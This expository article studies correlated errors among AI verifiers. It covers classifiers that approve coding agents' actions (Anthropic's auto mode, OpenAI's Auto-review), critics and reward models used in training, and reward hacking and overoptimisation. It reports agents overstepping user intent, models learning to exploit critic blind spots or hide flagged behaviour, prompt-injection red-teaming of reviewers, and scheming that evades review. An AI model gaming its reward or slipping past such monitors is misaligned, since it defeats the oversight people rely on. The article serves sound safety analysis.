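Errors that every checker misses limit how accurate any chain of checks can be, as *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) shows mathematically. Suppose a model produces 100 results, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and no checker catches 2 of the wrong ones. Even if an endless series of checkers removed the other 18 and no correct results, 2 of the remaining 82 would be wrong.

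Shared failure is less common on some tasks. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined four models' translations of Pali Buddhist texts. In 132 of the 150 passages where at least one model made a major error, only one translation was faulty. But the researchers looked only at translations that were unusually far from reference versions. This selection favours errors made by only one model, so the true proportion of shared errors may be higher.

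### Why models make the same mistakes

Developers train their models on much the same public web pages, so a misconception that is common online can reach all of them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests this, along with similar fine-tuning and architecture, as a reason why the forecast errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Forecasting exaggerates the problem, however. If three sensible forecasters all give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, they have the same error without sharing any fault.

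Shared errors are easier to link to a common base model. Many developers adapt an existing model instead of training one from scratch. In the larger of the two exam datasets, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a base architecture raised the rate of identical wrong answers by about 8 percentage points. Two Llama models, one of which could also process images, chose the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both missed.

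Models from different companies can make nearly identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A customer who paired the two to get independent answers would have gained almost nothing on those questions.

Models can also become more alike by training on each other's outputs. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones. These students correctly answered 42% of the questions that the small teacher got right but that the large model still got wrong when trained on correct answers instead. A student presumably picks up some of its teacher's mistakes too. A challenger that trains on the incumbent's past decisions may therefore become more accurate but less useful as a check.

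An organisation can make a challenger and an incumbent converge without any training if it selects the challenger that agrees most with the incumbent. Suppose the incumbent is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no cases, and the organisation uses the incumbent's past decisions as the answer key. A copy of the incumbent would score 100%, while a perfect challenger would score only 90%. A challenger that was wrong on a different 5% of cases would score 85%. The organisation would choose the copy, which could never expose the incumbent's errors.

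Selecting for accuracy may have a milder effect of the same kind. If every developer fixes the errors that popular tests reveal, the remaining errors will be those the tests miss. Knight and Leveson suggested a similar reason why common faults survived in the students' programs. This effect might help explain why more accurate models make more similar mistakes, but nobody has yet separated it from the other causes. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) measures how far models' errors depend on each other, but leaves the effects of common ancestry and of training on other models' outputs to future research.

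### Choosing between diversity and accuracy

When models vote, diversity does little to make up for low accuracy. Chen tested all 455 possible groups of three from a pool of 15 models. On average, a group's majority vote was 10 points less accurate than its best member on a hard set of questions and 2 points less accurate on an easier one, because two weak models could outvote a strong one. Diversity did help among models of similar accuracy, where a varied group of three beat three answers from the best single model by an average of 2.7 points.

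A challenger can't outvote the incumbent, so an organisation can accept a less accurate challenger if its errors differ enough from the incumbent's. Suppose the incumbent wrongly accepts 10% of bad proposals, and a challenger from the same family has the same error rate, with errors correlated at 0.36 with the incumbent's. By the formula, both wrongly accept 4.2% of bad proposals, so the challenger exposes 58% of the incumbent's errors. An equally accurate challenger from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, would expose 67%. If its error rate were about 15% instead, it would expose about the same share as the same-family challenger.

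The formula leaves out mistaken objections to good proposals. A diverse challenger that objects to twice as many good proposals may be a bad choice even if it exposes more errors.

The most direct test is to collect cases the incumbent is known to have got wrong, along with some it got right, and count how often each candidate objects to them. With only 50 known errors, an estimate that a challenger catches half of them has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so small differences between candidates mean little. If the organisation found those errors through an earlier challenger's objections, they will not include any that the earlier challenger shared with the incumbent, and a new challenger much like the old one will score too high.

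## Automatic reviewers of coding agents' actions

In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, compared people supervising a coding agent with a challenger model that it wanted to put in their place. It gave both the same dangerous commands and counted how many each stopped.

A coding agent is a language model that does software work on a user's computer. It writes code, runs commands, installs packages and sends files to other machines. Nearly all of these actions are harmless, but a single command can delete a database or publish a password. The agent therefore asks the user for permission before riskier actions. The oversight decision in this section is only whether to allow an action, since other models review the quality of the code.

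### Approval fatigue

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if one in a hundred were dangerous. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a task, but people can reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

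Users' settings are better evidence. Nearly half of the active users of the command-line version have written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules cover programs such as Python, which can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands, without looking closely. So did 61% of the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either, since 70% of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who hadn't.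 Most of the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more carelessly.

Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping the review when they were short of time. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as limited, so each prompt about a routine action leaves less for a dangerous one. On this view, a system that asks 500 times a day may be less safe than one that asks five times. Reviewers in the same study also agreed only moderately on which of 125 actions were risky, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

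### Anthropic's auto mode

In auto mode, a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, answers in the user's place. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026. In recent versions, every interactive terminal session starts in auto mode unless the user or their organisation chooses otherwise, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code first applies any rules the user has set, then lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder. The classifier judges most of what remains, including shell commands and anything that sends data over the network.

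The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives two reasons. The agent can't talk the classifier into approving something if the classifier never reads its arguments, and hostile text in a file or web page can't influence the classifier directly. The debate experiments give some support to the first reason, since judges became less accurate as a single adviser became more persuasive. When Anthropic tried including the omitted text, the classifier did worse on a set of real cases.

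The drawback is that the classifier can lack a fact it needs. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 4071, the classifier may be unable to determine whether that job was the user's.

In Anthropic's auto mode, a classifier allows or blocks a coding agent's actions. An explicit request from the user can justify many risky actions, but a vague one shouldn't. In one example, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent tries to delete branches on a shared server. The classifier should block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic designed the classifier to always block a few actions, such as sending secrets to an outside destination, even if the user requests them. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally to do one of these.

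After the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. The user can also approve the action from a list of recent denials. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. Approving the next prompt switches auto mode back on. An allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks but not the session total. In an automated run with nobody to ask, the blocked action doesn't happen and the agent keeps working, according to the September version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

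### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox where it can edit certain files and run commands but normally can't use the network. It asks for approval when it needs to do something outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a separate Codex agent that answers these requests instead of the user.

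This reviewer can use more information than Anthropic's. It receives the agent's visible messages and command results, though not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can look things up but not change anything. It returns a verdict with a reason. After a refusal, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same result through a workaround, but to find a materially safer approach or stop and ask. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's current turn.

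A user who disagrees with a refusal can authorise one retry of that exact action. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer is then told of the user's approval and judges the action again, but it can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Under manual approval, the user would have received 720 prompts instead of three.

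These numbers measure how rarely the system interrupts people, not how safe it is, since some of the 713 approvals may have been mistakes. The same is true of another OpenAI figure, that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved themselves. This is a reasonable way to measure inconvenience, but a reviewer scores higher if it approves requests that users approved carelessly. To measure safety, OpenAI used constructed cases, and the reviewer refused 90.3% of those in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted.

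### The test with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's study works as a champion/challenger test, with people as the champion. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text was different. Anthropic also had the classifier judge the same commands.

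The testers blocked 143 of them, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Unlike the strategies in FICO's tests, both reviewers judged every case, which makes it possible to compare their mistakes one by one. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
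|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier caught 800 of the 910 commands the testers missed, a coverage of 88%, so it would be an excellent challenger to them. The testers would be nearly useless as challengers to the classifier, because they caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, or 5%. Together they would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone, and a person would still have had to answer every prompt.

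The 5% figure is low mainly because the testers seldom blocked commands, and a challenger that seldom objects can't expose many errors, however independent it is. Shared blind spots played a smaller part, since the correlation between the two sets of misses is only about 0.09. If the testers had been as likely to block the classifier's misses as any other command, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. They caught 6, which suggests the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise.

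Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

It's hard to know how far these results apply to ordinary work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, but they also knew someone was evaluating them, which gave them a reason to concentrate that developers working alone don't have. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the agent and says that auto mode users at companies deliver about 25% more code changes. Small flaws in the design couldn't reverse a margin of 800 to 6, but it would be useful for an outside team to repeat the study with people working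 on their own projects.

The study also included no measure of wrongful blocks. A classifier that blocked everything would have stopped all 1,053 commands and been useless.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The agent had done something at least as serious as deleting rows from a working database, without being explicitly asked to, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

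These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so a lower share doesn't necessarily mean that serious harm was less common. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automatic ones. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 automatic ones would have contained serious harm, making auto mode slightly worse. Anthropic doesn't give the numbers that would rule this out.

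Users also choose their mode, and they may choose manual approval when mistakes could do more damage. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the software company Gusto describes switching from auto mode to manual approval when he works on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more serious accidents even if manual approval is just as safe as auto mode. There could also be a bias in the other direction, because agents run longer in auto mode and have more time to do damage in each session. The comparison is consistent with the tester study but would be weak evidence on its own.

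### The price of fewer false alarms

The best information on wrongful blocks comes from Anthropic's engineering report, which describes the classifier as of March 2026. The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks, the second stage reconsiders the action and reasons before it decides. If the first stage allows an action, it proceeds without going to the second.

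| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column comes from 10,000 actions by Anthropic's own staff. The second comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, so the true miss rate for both stages could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found these cases because an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing from the set, and the classifier may be worse at catching those.

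The second stage can only remove blocks, so adding it was bound to increase misses. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are. If 20 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, the first stage alone would wrongly block about 850 harmless actions and miss one or two dangerous ones. With both stages, wrongful blocks would fall to about 40 and misses would rise to three or four. The second stage would therefore prevent roughly 390 wrongful blocks for each additional dangerous action missed.

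A wrongful block usually just means the agent has to try again. If each one wastes a minute, 390 of them waste six and a half hours, which is far less harmful than losing a company's database. By this estimate, the stricter first stage would be better on its own wherever an agent could do serious damage.

The argument for the second stage is that users wouldn't tolerate the first on its own. If 8.5% of harmless actions were blocked, a session would reach the limit of twenty blocks after about 235 harmless actions, and the user would be back to answering prompts. At 0.4%, it would take about 5,000. Users who are interrupted too often tend to switch the checks off, which leaves nothing to stop a dangerous action.

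In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that helped more than it hurt. It has since moved the classifier to a newer model, so the current rates may differ.

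Even a low rate of false alarms adds up over a long session. Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions contained at least one block, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier "is doing real work". But if the classifier reviews 25 harmless actions per session and blocks 0.4% of them, about 10% of sessions will contain a false alarm. At those rates, Gusto's figure would be about the same even if its agents had never tried anything dangerous. Someone would have to read the blocked actions to find out whether they were dangerous.

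### Who challenges the new incumbent

Once the classifier takes over, it is the incumbent, and the user rarely sees what it approves. Anthropic asks users to send feedback about wrongful blocks, which interrupt their work, but users don't notice a wrongful approval unless it causes visible damage. A developer that acts on these complaints could make its classifier steadily more permissive, a "one-way ratchet" like the one Barr feared in bank stress tests.

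The limits on repeated refusals don't solve this problem, because only refusals count towards them, so a reviewer that wrongly approved everything would never trigger a prompt. The limits do help when an agent keeps pushing towards something it shouldn't do, or when the reviewer keeps misunderstanding the user's setup. If each harmless action had an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked, the chance of three wrongful blocks in a row would be about 1 in 16 million. Three in a row therefore probably have a common cause that a person should look into.

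That person may be no more careful than the testers who approved 86% of the dangerous commands. But a prompt that appears after three refusals is rarer and more alarming than routine prompts, so people may well read it properly. The tester study doesn't show whether they would, because nothing warned its participants that the dangerous prompt differed from the others.

Some users still review certain actions themselves. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, told Vorwerck that he uses auto mode for all his coding but reads the agent's comments on colleagues' work before they go out. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health set the classifier not to approve messages to other people. Reviewing the few actions they particularly care about is probably a better use of their attention than approving hundreds of routine commands. Anthropic says that auto mode is no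 substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

Outside testers can look for wrongful approvals directly. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It showed Anthropic some of the attacks that had got through, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Apollo then retested it with other attacks that Anthropic never had access to. The classifier now caught about half of the attacks it had missed before, but missed about 2% of those it had caught.

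Over both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Some of that improvement could be specific to the examples Anthropic had studied, so the unseen set is the better guide. The changes Apollo measured on that set would lower a 12% miss rate to about 8%, which suggests that most of the improvement carried over to new attacks. These figures do not estimate the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo chose its attacks to find weaknesses.

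Another outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tested whether material that an agent reads while working could make it act against its user. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models running without permission checks, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. The Codex results show the effect of a reviewer more clearly. With a GPT-5.6 model, 19% of the attempts succeeded with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review, so the reviewer prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Anthropic commissioned this comparison with its competitor, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed the result for Claude but wanted more independent confirmation.

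These reviewers do worse when requests leave it unclear what an agent is allowed to touch. In two studies of such requests, automatic reviewers approved most of the actions that went beyond what was allowed (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Permission Gate*; Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*). Trębacz and colleagues also state that Auto-review is no safeguard against scheming, in which a model deliberately hides what it is trying to do.

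The reviewer can also make the same mistakes as the agent. Anthropic's classifier normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5, but in some configurations it runs on the same model as the agent. Withholding the agent's explanations from the classifier stops the agent from passing on its reasoning, but two copies of one model may still misread an ambiguous request in the same way.

An outside test like Apollo's lasts a few weeks, while the reviewer changes with each new model and set of instructions. For a standing check, a company could regularly give the reviewer known dangerous commands that never run, as Anthropic did with its testers. The company would learn more this way than by having people read a random sample of approvals, because dangerous approvals are rare. In the example of 10,000 actions, a 1% sample would contain about 100 approvals and have only about a 3% chance of including any of the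 three or four dangerous ones. Someone other than the reviewer's developers would need to write the test commands and keep replacing them, or the developers would end up tuning the reviewer to the test.

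## Training a model against its critic

A developer can also train a coding agent to satisfy its challenger. This is common, because a model that finds faults in finished work can also score thousands of attempts during training. But the challenger's mistakes then do more damage. If the challenger only judges finished work, a fault it can't detect gets through as often as it occurs. In training, the agent gets the same reward for work with an undetectable fault as for a correct answer, because the challenger accepts both. If the faulty work is easier to produce, the agent will learn to produce more of it.

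Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, 100 of them faulty, and a critic (a challenger that writes out its objections) catches 90 of the 100. The ten it misses all fail on unusual inputs. The developer then trains the model until the critic stops objecting. If the model learns to write 45 of the 90 correctly and makes the other 45 fail on unusual inputs instead, 55 faulty programs remain. Training has nearly halved the number of faulty programs, but the share that the unchanged critic catches has fallen from 90% to zero.

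Training strengthens whatever behavior is rewarded, so a model can learn to exploit gaps in its critic without having to identify them, whereas a bank that games a stress test has to find the gaps in the regulator's model.

### Bugs inserted on purpose

To train a critic, a developer needs work with known faults. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The researchers asked for bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts.

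The programmers then ranked several critiques of the damaged code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell a good critique from one that merely sounded confident. OpenAI trained one model to predict their rankings, then trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques that the first model scored highly. Critics trained only on undamaged code did much worse.

CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On code with ChatGPT's own bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one 63% of the time. A person had already caught each of those bugs, so the test left out bugs people tend to overlook. This probably favoured the human reviewers.

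The models also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints than people did. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also contained more false claims. To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and chose the one with the highest score, which added a bonus for every passage criticised to the critique's predicted ranking. A larger bonus produced longer critiques. The researchers couldn't say which balance was best for training, because testing this would have required a separate training run for each setting. People who edited CriticGPT's drafts caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and included fewer invented ones.

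In another test, CriticGPT examined ChatGPT training examples that a human rater had called flawless. When it objected to an answer, a second person who read the objection agreed 24% of the time that the answer had a substantial problem. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. Some of the difference must come from selection, because the 24% covers only answers CriticGPT objected to. Some reviewers may also have accepted a persuasive but mistaken objection.

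Inserted bugs also differ from the mistakes that models make naturally. McAleese and colleagues suggested training a model to insert more realistic bugs. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) automates this for reasoning problems. One model learns to corrupt correct steps so that a second model still accepts them, while the second learns to detect the corruption. This produces subtle errors without paying people to write them, but errors that fool a detector may still differ from a model's natural mistakes.

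### Code reviewers in daily use

OpenAI's later reviewer can read a whole codebase and run programs, which CriticGPT couldn't. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain why they use different reviewers for training and for helping developers. Let *p* be the chance that a comment is right, *S* the saving if it is, *V* the cost of checking it and *F* the harm from a false alarm. The comment is worth making if *pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F* > 0, that is, if *p* > (*V* + *F*)/(*S* + *F*).

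If a real bug wastes an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm does ten minutes' worth of harm, the reviewer should comment when it is at least 21% sure. In training, nobody reads the comments, so the checking time may be zero. If a false alarm then does only one minute's worth of harm, the threshold falls to under 2%. A critic used in training can therefore object on slight suspicion, but a model trained to avoid those objections may write overcautious code.

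Developers changed their code in response to about half of the OpenAI reviewer's comments, but independent figures for other tools are much lower. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) examined more than 22,000 comments from 16 AI tools on GitHub. The software company FeatBit summarises the results of that study and of a second one, which covered 278,790 review conversations.

| Source | Comments | Share that led to a change |
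|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues | OpenAI's reviewer, on human-written code | 53% |
| | OpenAI's reviewer, on code by its agent Codex | 46% |
| FeatBit, on the 16 tools | AI, on specific passages | 6.5% to 19.2% |
| | AI, on whole files | 0.9% to 4.2% |
| | Human | 60% |
| FeatBit, on the second study | AI suggestions | 16.6% |
| | Human suggestions | 56.5% |

The tools, projects and counting methods all differ, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from a better reviewer. A comment that led to no change may also have been correct but unimportant.

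Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a system in which several agents search each proposed change for bugs and then check the findings before posting them. The share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after Anthropic introduced the system. The company reports that its engineers mark less than 1% of findings as incorrect, but they can ignore a doubtful finding without marking it, so the true error rate may be higher. A review takes about 20 minutes and usually costs $15 to $25, and a person still has to approve the change.

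None of these figures measures how many bugs the reviewer misses. This matters particularly at OpenAI, where the same underlying model writes and reviews code. To check whether the model has learned to evade its own review, Trębacz and colleagues compare how often the reviewer finds useful problems in Codex's code and in human code. They found it similarly effective on both, but they acknowledge that this is only a rough proxy. If Codex learned to write bugs that the reviewer couldn't see, the remaining comments might be just as useful as before. The reviewer would comment less often (it now comments on 36% of changes written entirely by Codex), but that would also happen if Codex's code improved.

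A test with known bugs is a little less reassuring. The reviewer found a smaller share of the bugs in Codex's code than in human code, and the gap widened when the reviewer had less computing time. Shared blind spots could explain this, but so could a difference in how hard the two sets of bugs were to find.

### Reward models and ensembles

Most training of this kind uses a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score instead of writing objections. It usually learns from pairs of responses that people have compared. If two responses score *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted probability that people will prefer the first is 1/(1 + *e*^(*r*₂ − *r*₁)), so a response that scores two points higher than another has a predicted 88% chance of being preferred.

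The developer then trains a language model to raise its score. At first the model's responses usually improve, but eventually their real quality falls while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation. To limit it, developers often penalise the model for drifting too far from the original model's responses, but that also limits real improvement.

Another precaution is to use an ensemble, a group of reward models whose scores for each response are combined. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining five scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and penalizing disagreement by subtracting λ times the variance from the average. The invented scores below show how the methods differ when λ is 0.5.

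| Response | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent | 3, 4, 4, 3, 4 | 3.6 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Bad, and one model is fooled | 9, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 4.0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Bad, and all five are fooled | 8, 9, 8, 9, 8 | 8.4 | 8 | 8.3 |

Averaging wrongly puts the second response above the first, while the two cautious methods reject it. No method helps with the third.

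Coste and colleagues used a much larger reward model as a stand-in for human judgment. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 responses to each prompt, the cautious methods prevented overoptimisation. These methods beat a single reward model by about 30%, or about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but stopped it only when combined with a small drift penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

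In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used human preferences and found more persistent problems. They built some ensembles by fine-tuning one base model five times, as Coste and colleagues had done, and others from five base models trained separately from scratch. When the reward models chose among candidate summaries, the chosen summaries beat the original model's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble built from one base model, and 90% with an ensemble built from five.

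But even the more varied ensembles shared errors. When models were trained for helpfulness, about 50% of their answers were lists, up from about 8% in the human preference data, although people had not preferred lists. Summaries doubled in length when the goal was general quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when it was factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models all extrapolate in the same wrong way once responses no longer resemble their training data. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a version of this, in which a larger ensemble cancels independent errors but converges on any bias its members share.

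Shared errors matter more in training than in ordinary review. When an ensemble penalises disagreement, a model gains nothing by fooling only one member, so it can mainly exploit errors that fool them all. A low error correlation on ordinary outputs is therefore weak evidence that an ensemble will resist a model trained against it.

### Stronger verifiers

Later studies have used much larger models as scorers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to answer medical and science questions. A verifier compared each answer with a checklist written for that question, and the reward was the weighted share of items the verifier credited. The study used two verifiers, GPT-4o-mini, which is a cheap older model, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies, which took no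 part in training, then checked the same items. The table gives the share of newly credited items that all three panel members rejected.

| Training verifier | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only about 10% of the medical items. By the end, most of the new credit it gave the model being trained was for wrong answers. On a separate medical benchmark, the trained model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

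The stronger verifier made the same kinds of mistakes as the weaker one, but about one seventh as many. Both accepted answers that met only part of an item, only implied the required point, or were on the right topic but not specific enough. For example, if an item requires a drug and its dose, a verifier might accept an answer that names only the drug.

How much a model can exploit a verifier depends on the pattern of the verifier's errors as well as their rate. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tested a verifier that accepted the right answer and certain wrong ones, keeping its error rate fixed while varying how many questions had the same accepted wrong answer. Exploitation increased as more questions shared one, presumably because what the model learned on one question was also rewarded on the others. The effect disappeared when each question had its own copy of the model, which supports this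 explanation. Whether the model drifted toward or away from the shared wrong answer also depended on the size of the training steps, so a model doesn't always exploit a shared error.

### Keeping one challenger out of training

The panel in Mahmoud and colleagues' study shows why a developer should keep a challenger that never supplies a reward. GPT-4o-mini's own scores rose almost to the end of training, and only the outside panel showed that real progress had levelled off. Keeping a challenger out of training also preserves a source of evidence, since OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that penalising what a monitor flags can teach a model to hide it.

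A held-out challenger needs different training data as well as a separate role. Eisenstein and colleagues checked their results with two larger models, only one of which was trained on the same human preferences as the reward models. The other detected more overoptimisation.

The panel may also need to judge answers by more than a checklist. Even with the stronger verifier, judges that used Mahmoud and colleagues' checklists preferred the trained model, while judges that compared whole answers without a checklist preferred the original. The trained model covered more of the listed points but became less accurate and less concise. A panel that used only the checklists would have missed this decline, however independent its members were.

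The protection also weakens with use. If a developer tries 50 versions of a training run and releases the one that the held-out challenger scores highest, it has selected partly for that challenger's mistakes. Using the score only to decide whether to stop a single run selects for those mistakes much less. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a stopping signal that takes fewer resources and measures how closely the model's usual answers resemble those it gives when it can see the checklist. In all four runs, this signal peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, so a developer could rely on it routinely and run the panel less often.

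### Refreshing the critic

If a model learns to avoid a critic's objections, the developer can retrain the critic on the model's latest work. *RLAC* (2025) does this with a generator, a critic and a validator. The generator writes a biography or a program, and the critic names one likely fault, such as a false statement or a test the program will fail. The validator checks the statement against Wikipedia or runs the test. If the fault is real, the critic earns 1 and the generator earns 0. If it isn't, the generator earns 1 and the critic earns 0. The critic doesn't need to list every fault, because one is enough to show that the work isn't fully correct.

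When the researchers froze the critic, the share of its proposed tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds. The share stayed above 39% when they kept retraining it. The generator's performance differed less between the two critics. It solved 93.3% of the 164 problems in one benchmark with the retrained critic and 92.1% with the frozen one, a difference of two problems.

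The results for eight-sentence biographies are also mixed:

| Training | True statements | False statements | Factual accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
| Retrained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |
| Validator replaced by random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 0.607 |

*RLAC* treats the higher accuracy from training against a frozen critic as superficial because the generator achieved it partly by saying less. That criticism is fair if readers want full biographies, but someone who mainly wants to avoid false statements might prefer the shorter ones.

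*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied repeated retraining of reward models in a simulation. Overoptimisation tended to decrease from round to round, but when new rounds were started in certain ways, the language model often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. A better critic therefore doesn't necessarily undo what a model learned from a worse one, so a developer should keep earlier versions of the model in case it needs to go back to them. *Cooper* (2025) updates the reward model and the language model together, and also reports less exploitation. It uses simple rules that are rarely wrong when they mark an answer correct, which gives the reward model a reference point that doesn't depend on either model.

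If a developer refreshes the critic every round, a fall in objections doesn't show that the model has improved, because the change in the critic could also have caused it. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, warns that a verifier's published error rates no longer hold once a robot trains against it. The developer therefore still needs a fixed challenger, kept out of training, to measure the model's progress.

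### Rewarding only confirmed faults

A critic in training can also game its reward. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier to grade mathematical proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its grade and an expert's. If a proof deserved 0, the verifier could grade it 0, invent a fault to justify the grade, and still earn the full reward.

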